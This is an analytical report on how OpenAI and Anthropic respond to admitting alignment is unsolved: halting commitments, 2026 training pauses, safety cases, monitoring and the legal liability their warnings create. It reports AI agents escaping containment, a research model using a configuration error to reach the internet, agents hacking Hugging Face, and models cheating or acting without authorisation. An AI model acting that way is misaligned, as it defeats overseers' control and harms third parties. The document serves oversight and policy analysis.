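The team's deadline for solving the core technical problems is July 2027. The closest thing to a progress report came in September 2026, when Jakub Pachocki warned that no lab had sufficiently solved alignment. OpenAI announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern", according to Axios. This resembles the first step of the 2023 plan, but that plan was for an automated alignment researcher, and an intern that speeds up all of OpenAI's research also brings superintelligence closer.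 AI research is moving fast enough that success by July is still possible. But OpenAI said in 2023 that it would have to convince outside experts, and its own chief scientist does not yet consider the problem sufficiently solved.

### The conditions for stopping

A promise to halt development is most useful if a company sets the conditions before it has a valuable model in development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development among the features that companies' policies share. These commitments typically apply if a dangerous capability appears before the company has safeguards for it.

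Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally contained such a commitment, which Jared Kaplan described to senators in 2023. The company withdrew it in February 2026. TNW's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that Anthropic argued the world would be less safe if one company stopped while its rivals continued.

That may be right, but Anthropic also had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It could reply that it had hoped governments would soon turn such promises into rules for everybody, but that they didn't. Still, the company gave up the commitment when it was much closer to having to keep it.

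In October 2023, in an update for Britain's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI promised its own policy, a Preparedness Framework with a range of actions to prevent catastrophe and a dedicated team to run it. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous area, OpenAI will not release it until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

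An advisory group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards are needed. Top management can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI therefore decides for itself what "sufficiently" means. It also said in 2025 that it might "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025).

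| Date | Company | Condition for stopping or continuing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training of more powerful models if it scales faster than it can meet its safety requirements |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Require adequate safeguards before releasing a "High" model, and during development of a "Critical" one. A rival's conduct may change the requirements. |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Withdraws the pledge to pause, because rivals might not |
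| August 2026 | OpenAI | Will rewrite the framework to cover training as well as release |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Says that frontier training by trial and error should continue only with written safety documentation |

OpenAI's other policy document of 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, changed less. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August, OpenAI had decided that the Preparedness Framework needed rebuilding. Most of its text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

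By then, both companies had made some of their restraint depend on what competitors did. This protects each from losing ground to a reckless rival, but it also lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

### The first "Critical" model

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's strictest threshold. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, roughly the ability to break into very well-defended computer systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it continued smaller training runs and tests.

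Bilge reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, also describes it as a commitment to pause. On that reading, OpenAI only partly kept its promise, because some of its work on Astra continued. But the framework's general rule is to have adequate safeguards during development, and OpenAI can say it continued only the work that met its new security standards.

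On 1 September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated as Critical and that a broad release was coming soon. OpenAI released it two days later with its strongest hacking abilities restricted, less than four weeks after the company first thought the model might have crossed the Critical threshold. The safeguards may have been good enough, but OpenAI made that judgment itself while wanting to sell the model.

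### The pauses and the withheld model

The August pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any AI development over safety. It delayed some projects by more than two weeks. OpenAI said that moving its research to more secure systems had caused "great cost and delays", and many jobs stayed paused until their systems met the new standard. Automated monitors now check all trial-and-error training and testing in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the cost of running the models it covered.

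OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own post listed that incident as one of two developments behind the changes. In a later account of Astra's release, OpenAI said it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its systems, and had held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer than the two weeks. It had already stopped using the unreleased research model involved in the attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

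Anthropic's actions that summer are harder to reconcile with its statements. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. About two weeks later, it revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The dates suggest that the pause overlapped with the mid-August statement or came very close to it. Anthropic paused even though it had withdrawn its promise to do so, and it told the public only afterwards. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

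OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and had resumed by 24 October. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Only a month earlier, the company had announced stronger barriers between its models and the internet. OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping, but the August safeguards were not enough.

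During that second pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence from an agent, so OpenAI was giving up something it could have sold. The later GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's December tests. A delay is meant to allow this kind of improvement, though outsiders cannot tell how much of it came from this one.

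Neither OpenAI pause lasted much more than a month, and the first covered only part of its training. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that when Altman was discussing a coordinated pause with his staff in September, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. The shortage gave OpenAI another reason to train less, so talk of a pause should be read with caution. However, it doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld a finished model or spent so much on monitoring.

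### New rules for training

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines that go further than either pause. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. Safety cases, which airlines and nuclear power stations use, are written arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The people who want to start a run have to show why it is safe, so a lack of evidence counts against going ahead.

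卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, lists the internal checks:

- A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it.
- The reviewers are a head of research or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if staff do not acknowledge an urgent alert in time.
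- After a serious incident, OpenAI publishes what its investigation found.

The veto is the most important of these, because any one reviewer can stop a run, and the reviewers include Pachocki, the chief scientist. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, which could replace anyone who keeps using the veto. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

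OpenAI had put more of this into practice by 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, training stops automatically, and a central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to.

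These measures do more to contain a misaligned model than to align it. That is a reasonable response to the admission, since a company that can't rely on its training needs good barriers. Such barriers will be less reassuring against a superintelligence, which might find gaps its developers did not imagine.

OpenAI's foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, also appointed Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano had warned in September about losing control of AI, so OpenAI clearly did not choose him for reassuring views. As one director, he can ask hard questions, but he needs other directors' votes to stop anything.

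### Staff, money and lobbying

OpenAI was losing some of the people who would have to judge its safeguards in August, even as it announced stronger ones. The Financial Times reported that the company had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had crossed the dangerous thresholds, and moved senior researchers to other teams. OpenAI denied this. The two accounts may differ mainly over what counts as breaking up a team. OpenAI had also described the end of the superalignment team as a way of spreading its work around.

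Specialists can do better work alongside the people who train the models. But a separate team has its own leader who can object, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the same work continues once it is spread across other teams. Axios lists other recent departures, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led a team on the company's mission and alignment. Losing that many senior safety people in a short time is a bad sign, whatever happened to the Preparedness team.

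Anthropic's spending plans are a more serious obstacle to restraint. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. To meet them, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing, which in this market requires better models. He also interprets its prospectus to mean that its core business plan is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't.

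Five weeks after Anthropic published that plan, Dario Amodei asked for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The plan and the request are consistent if Anthropic means to race until a limit applies to everyone and then obey it. But a company can't expect much credit for wanting a limit while it is still investing on that scale in the work the limit would restrict.

OpenAI's lobbying shows a similar gap between general positions and particular measures. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, accuses it of fighting mandatory state audits. OpenAI said in a policy statement that it wanted mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do, and that it would support state laws until Congress passed them. It backed four California bills, including one that would set up a system for independent safety assessments and another that would set standards for AI auditors.

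If Bores is right, OpenAI has opposed rules that legislators could have passed while asking for others that do not yet exist. The company may sincerely prefer one national law to fifty different ones, but standards for auditors do not by themselves require any developer to let an auditor in. OpenAI's position would be much more convincing if it published the text of an audit requirement it would accept, including who chooses the auditor and what happens when a model fails.

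### Pacing the Frontier

The strongest joint statement from inside the industry, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its signatories say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools for automated AI development, where AI systems increasingly design their own successors.

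A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories on the first day |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

The signatories included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

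The signatories wanted the option of a pause later, with someone neutral checking that every company kept to it, but they did not ask any company to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". The tools for checking would have to let an outsider verify, for example, that a rival in another country had stopped a large training run. Nobody can improvise such tools in an emergency, so it makes sense to ask for them before agreeing on when to use them.

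But signing the letter did not commit the companies to change their own behaviour. The pauses that followed are better evidence that they acted. A well-known OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the letter, and hoped that next time the companies would act before losing control of something. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called them a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than each company deciding as it goes along.

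Anthropic has been fairly clear that it will not do most of this alone. In June it published a post warning about AI that improves itself. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the post as a call for a global pause, although Anthropic made any slowdown conditional on its peers joining. At the start of September it again asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators on its own but thinks the rest is useless unless the whole industry takes part. The training delay it announced in November was a small exception.

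OpenAI has moved towards the same position. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that pacing needed collective action by the companies together with government intervention, and promised concrete proposals soon. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each limit, starting with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and published its own scores over time. It left open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the check.

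### What a company could do without its rivals

A company that believed its own admission would want to slow down if it could. Both companies are probably right that if one of them stopped for years, the others would keep going. But fear of losing the race is a much weaker reason to avoid steps that would hardly slow the company down.

| Act | Could a company do it alone? | The record by December 2026 |
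|---|---|---|
| Regularly publish how much computing power goes to safety research | Yes | Anthropic gave a figure for one sample week. OpenAI has left its 20% pledge unexplained. |
| Let outsiders examine training as well as finished models | Yes | Anthropic committed to this in September, and OpenAI announced outside assessments during training |
| Set conditions for stopping, and let an outsider judge whether they are met | Yes, at some risk | Anthropic withdrew its pledge. OpenAI lets its own senior staff veto training. |
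| Support a specific law that requires audits | Yes | OpenAI supports national rules and standards for auditors, but critics say it fights state audit requirements |
| Withhold a model that fails its alignment tests | Yes, while it can afford to | OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Slow the whole frontier for a year or more | No | Both companies have asked for coordination |

The companies have done the most just after an incident frightened them, and the least when a promise would restrict them later. Publishing safety spending would be the easiest step, because revealing what share of its chips a company uses for alignment would tell competitors little and is unlikely to make it fall behind. Accepting an outside judge is riskier, because the judge might tell the company to stop while a rival is catching up. The company could limit that risk by agreeing in advance to stop only for a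 fixed period, such as the length of its lead.

A company can't carry out the slowdown alone, but it could publish a conditional offer that names the competitors who would have to join, the training everyone would stop, for how long, and what inspection it would accept. It would lose nothing if the others refused, and if they accepted, they would have the agreement they all say they want. Anthropic's statement in June and OpenAI's proposal in December are both steps toward such an offer, but neither is specific enough for a rival to sign.

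## What the law makes of a developer that has admitted the danger

By December 2026 at least eleven US states had sued OpenAI over the safety of its products, and four nonprofits had asked a California court to stop five companies from developing stronger models. Several of these plaintiffs quote the companies' own warnings. American law has no general offence of building something after calling it dangerous. How much the warnings help the plaintiffs depends on the claim, and an admission that supports one claim can defeat another.

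In 2023, OpenAI said that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. Fraud usually requires a false statement, or silence about something the defendant had a duty to reveal, and a victim who relied on it and lost something as a result. Because OpenAI published its warning, it has a good defense against any claim that it hid the general problem. But if its salespeople had promised a hospital that every future model would reliably follow instructions, the same warning would help the hospital show that the company knew better.

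A failure-to-warn claim also depends on what the company did not say. A warning has to reach the people at risk and describe the danger they face, and parents cannot learn from a blog post about superintelligence how ChatGPT might answer a suicidal teenager.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Effect of an admission about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The defendant knowingly misled somebody, who relied on it and lost by it | Answers the charge of hiding the general danger, but may help to show that a specific reassurance was knowingly false |
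| Failure to warn | A reasonable warning would have reduced a foreseeable danger | Little, unless it reached the people at risk and described what hurt them |
| Defective design | The product was more dangerous than it should have been | May show that the danger was foreseeable, and excuses nothing |
| Negligence | The defendant left out a reasonable precaution, and this caused harm | Makes it harder to call a similar danger unforeseeable |
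| Recklessness | The defendant knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Helps to prove knowledge, but not the rest |

### Two tests of recklessness

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, wrote both standard definitions of recklessness. Under its Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on for their criminal law, a person is reckless if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation.

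The admissions are most useful for proving that a developer was conscious of the risk, which the Model Penal Code requires for recklessness. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, can hardly deny being aware of a danger he has given a 25% chance. His beliefs matter more than a researcher's because, for most serious crimes, the Code holds a company responsible only if its board or a senior manager authorised the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. Being worried is no defence, since people can consciously take a risk that frightens them.

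No fixed percentage makes a risk "substantial". A small chance of death can be enough if the person taking the risk has no good reason for it, and a 10% chance of killing everybody would pass any sensible threshold. But the relevant risk under the Code is the one that results from the defendant's own conduct, and the published estimates cover AI as a whole.

The companies have the most room to argue over "unjustifiable". A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten if the patient would otherwise die. A developer would say that its work cures diseases and keeps less careful rivals from leading the field, and a jury would have to decide whether to believe it. The developer could also point out that its competitors do the same, which makes a gross deviation harder to prove. That argument could still fail, because courts have long accepted that a whole industry can be careless.

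The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law on civil wrongs, sets two conditions for recklessness. The defendant must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to others in the same position. The burden of taking an available precaution must also have been so slight, compared with the risk, that failing to take it shows indifference to the risk.

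Under this test, a plaintiff does best to argue that the developer should have taken a modest precaution. Few judges would call abandoning frontier AI a slight burden, even though the risk weighed against it may be enormous. A plaintiff can much more easily argue that a company testing agents it knows can hack should have monitored them properly.

### Where the case is weak

Tort law mostly compensates people for injuries, so nobody can collect damages for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, although courts can sometimes order a defendant to stop before anyone is hurt. Criminal law goes further, because the Model Penal Code includes an offence of reckless endangerment, which requires danger but no injury. A prosecutor would still have to prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt, which would be hard to do with estimates that the people who made them call guesses.

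Even when harm happens, a developer is liable only if the harm came from the risk that made its conduct wrongful. Law teachers use the example of an adult who hands a child a loaded gun, which the child drops on somebody's foot. Handing over the gun was reckless because the child might shoot someone, not because the child might drop it. An admission that superintelligence might escape human control likewise doesn't show that OpenAI was reckless about tax advice. It is much more relevant to a case about AI agents breaking out of a test.

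State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that Evan Hubinger called the risk from current models low and was worried about future systems capable of recursive self-improvement. Most headlines left out this caveat, but Anthropic's lawyers would raise it.

The excuse that somebody else would have built the same AI works less well in court than in an argument about ethics. If a company's agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the company has caused that damage, even if a rival's agent might have done the same a month later. The excuse is a better answer to the claim that a company has raised the world's total risk, because the plaintiff then has to compare the actual world with a hypothetical one in which the company didn't build the AI.

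### A warning is not permission

A manufacturer can't make an unsafe design acceptable by warning people about it. If a cheap guard would keep fingers out of a saw, a warning sticker is not enough. Under the Restatement's volume on product liability, the test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and according to its commentary, warnings are no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

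The admission creates a difficulty for plaintiffs, because if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, they can't point to a safer way of building one. Courts can find a product too dangerous to sell even when no safer version exists, but they rarely do. Florida is friendlier to plaintiffs because its courts don't require an alternative design and also ask whether a product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect.

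OpenAI could also argue that a chatbot isn't a product, because product liability law developed around physical goods. But this defence is far from certain to work, since a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app go ahead in May 2025.

Even a perfect warning doesn't bind people who never accepted the risk. Someone who reads about the dangers of skydiving and jumps anyway may lose the right to sue over them, but a person they land on hasn't agreed to anything. ChatGPT's terms of service don't bind the owner of a computer that OpenAI's agents attack, and a prospectus doesn't bind strangers either. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors that misaligned systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". An injured stranger could use that sentence to show that Anthropic foresaw the danger.

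### The companies' words as evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true, but they make an exception for an opponent's own statements. Under the federal rules, an employee's statement can also be used against the employer if it concerns the employee's job and was made while the employee still worked there. Hubinger's reply to Jacob Coxon meets both conditions, and a disclaimer that he spoke only for himself would not keep it out. Coxon had resigned, so a plaintiff would probably need him to testify.

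California's rule is narrower and generally admits an employee's statement against the company only if the employee had authority to speak for it on that subject. Amodei's essays should easily meet that test, but Anthropic could contest the admission of Hubinger's post. Several of the cases are in state court in San Francisco, where the California rule applies.

Judges can also exclude evidence that would inflame a jury much more than inform it, so a judge might well exclude a prediction of human extinction from a trial about dangerous medical advice. Plaintiffs generally can't use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence, because that would give companies a reason not to make them. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 therefore shouldn't count as proof that it was negligent before then.

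A defendant's knowledge of a danger matters most for punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. In the textbook case, a California appeal court in 1981 upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford for a boy burned when a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire after a collision. The Ford managers' knowledge was damning because it concerned the part that failed. They knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable and had turned down inexpensive fixes.

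California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for punitive damages, and malice can include wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. An officer, director or managing agent must have been personally involved in the misconduct or approved it. A developer's general fear of superintelligence wouldn't meet this standard in a case about a different harm, but evidence that the developer ignored a memo about the failure that hurt the plaintiff might.

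### What carelessness costs

Most claims don't need recklessness, because negligence is enough. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for it in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss:

burden < probability × loss

Suppose a developer could move its test agents onto a network with no route to the internet for $25 million. This would cut the chance of a serious attack on other companies from 3% to 1%, and such an attack would cost them $2 billion. The precaution is worth:

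(3% − 1%) × $2 billion = $40 million

That is more than $25 million, so the developer is negligent if it doesn't bother.

The formula can also be applied to extinction, but nobody could enforce the result. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, the loss is $80 quadrillion, and a precaution that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $80 billion. But shareholders in a company with a market value of $1 trillion can lose at most that $1 trillion, so their stake justifies spending only $1 million on the same precaution. After an extinction, there would be no plaintiff, no court and no company to pay, so the threat of damages can do little to deter it.

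This problem is milder in a smaller catastrophe. If an accident costs $20 trillion, the same company can pay at most a twentieth of that before going bankrupt.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts make developers pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens. Courts would award punitive damages in smaller cases where a system's failure showed that it could have done far more harm, and the victim wouldn't have to prove malice or recklessness. Weil would also hold developers of advanced AI liable without proof of carelessness, as the law already does for blasting with explosives, and require them to carry insurance.

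Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster that costs $50 trillion, which is an expected loss of $50 million. If there is a 20% chance that the model will first cause a revealing near miss, then under Weil's proposal the court should add $250 million to the damages for that near miss. The developer then expects to pay 20% of $250 million, or $50 million, and has a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk. The Hugging Face attack, which did limited damage but showed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents, is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind.

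The most obvious objection is that courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Developers' published estimates would be a natural starting point, which would give executives a strong reason to stop publishing them. Developers would also have more to gain by hiding near misses or settling them quietly.

The Constitution may also limit the punitive damages Weil proposes. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will seldom be lawful, and in 2007 that juries can't punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's damages could easily be hundreds of times the compensation, and they are for harm to the whole world. Legislation might solve part of this, but probably not all.

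The most important objection for alignment is that there may be no near miss before a catastrophe. If a misaligned model behaved well until it could overcome human control, courts would have no earlier failure to rule on. Weil's scheme would usefully make companies take more care over failures that appear early, but it can't replace rules that apply before training.

### What investors can sue over

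The risk factors in a prospectus protect the company from shareholder lawsuits. A shareholder who loses money has to show that the company misled investors, which is hard if it warned of exactly what happened. Courts also accept that specific warnings can stop an optimistic forecast from being misleading. Congress strengthened this protection in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic's October prospectus relies on the older doctrine that courts developed.

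Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can also sue over a prospectus that misstates or omits a fact that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. They don't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly, but the company itself has hardly any such defence.

State of AI pointed out the difficulty before Anthropic filed. If the company described extinction as its staff do, plaintiffs' lawyers could use the filing as a signed admission, but if it toned the danger down, it would contradict what a senior employee had already said on record. Anthropic chose the more cautious wording, which raises the question of whether an investor could sue over the difference between the filing and its staff's statements.

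A legal claim based on the extinction estimate looks weak because Hubinger's 10% is an opinion, and in *Omnicare* (2015) the Supreme Court held that a company giving its own opinion doesn't have to mention every fact against it. A better claim would rest on his statement that Anthropic had no plan yet to align superintelligence, because whether a plan exists is a question of fact. Anthropic could answer that it had warned investors its safeguards were incomplete, and that his posts had been in the national news for weeks. Damages depend mainly on a fall in the share price, and the stock rose on its first day of trading.

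Companies get into more trouble when they describe something as a possibility after it has happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over filings that treated security failures as a hypothetical risk when the company already knew about one. Anthropic avoided this mistake by reporting its models' break-ins. Its warning that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" would be riskier if insiders knew it had already declined.

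Shareholders who dislike how Anthropic handles the danger may have few other remedies. The company warned them that its structure could make it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

### California's rule against false statements

California's frontier AI act of 2025, SB 53, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not misstate whether they are following their own published safety frameworks. The act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

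The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with a biological weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A vague remark about superintelligence may fall outside this definition, but a false claim that a company monitors all its agents is much closer to what the act covers.

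The act doesn't distinguish between false reassurance and false alarm, so an executive who knowingly exaggerated the catastrophic risk from a current model to make it sound powerful could in principle break the law too. An honest admission is legally safe, and silence about general fears mostly is too, so the act does little to make companies disclose more than it specifically requires.

A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law. It can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, which partly addresses the complaint that companies weaken their promises without telling anyone. But the penalties are small. Only the state attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, and a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes.

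### What the 2026 complaints quote

Florida has used the executives' warnings most directly. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June against OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, quotes Altman's 2015 remark that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", which he followed with a comment about the great companies AI would create in the meantime. It also quotes his blog post about superhuman AI wiping people out, the extinction warning that accompanied the superalignment pledge, and his list of supplies in case AI attacks, including guns, gold and gas masks.

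The state uses this to argue that Altman knew of the danger and ignored it. In its defective design claim, the state says OpenAI and Altman knew ChatGPT could cause harm, "including—according to them—the extinction of humanity". That stretches what Altman said, since he was talking about superhuman machines, years before ChatGPT existed. His supplies are better evidence that he took the danger seriously, but he was preparing for the same distant danger.

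The Florida Attorney General has a much better admission elsewhere in the complaint. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model might produce content such as "advice on committing crimes" if given unsafe input. This admission concerns the product itself and the kind of harm at issue, since the state alleges that ChatGPT helped people plan shootings. Florida also alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing for GPT-4o to one week to launch before Google, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If Florida can prove this, it can argue that OpenAI was reckless without relying on the risk of extinction.

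The complaint's counts include negligence, gross negligence, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance. In the gross negligence count, Florida alleges "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives and safety, using the wording of the state's law on punitive damages. It also alleges that the superalignment team received only 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, mostly on its oldest chips. The complaint gives the year of OpenAI's pledge of computing power to the team as 2022, but OpenAI made it in 2023.

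In September, Florida asked for an order halting ChatGPT development, arguing that OpenAI couldn't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The request was still pending in mid-November.

Eight more states sued on 14 October, with the same lawyers and many identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe without good grounds (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also cite the company's admissions about the Hugging Face incident and treat its unmet computing pledge as part of a façade of safety. Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*,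 2026). Later that month, Texas sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws over harmful advice and a chatbot it calls addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

California's November case links a developer's admission most closely to the harm. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", partly because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state also alleges that the company told the public its tests were secure and closely watched while missing signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint quotes current and former employees on the risk of "catastrophic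 and irreversible loss of control", but California sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, which let it seek an order to fix the problem before a catastrophe happens.

In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business of unlawful practices that include recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence. They quote Altman's 2015 remark and Amodei's 25% figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 13 November.

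Under this law, private plaintiffs have to show that they lost money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the case might meet this requirement. The groups would then have to persuade a single state judge to freeze an industry, largely because of what it might do later. The executives' warnings are most relevant to that request, but also furthest from being enough to win it.

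Bot Mutiny also mentions a lawsuit with the opposite complaint, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. If that claim succeeds, a company that takes its own warnings seriously could be liable for agreeing with competitors to slow down, which most of the others say is necessary. Congress or the antitrust authorities could prevent this by allowing such agreements.
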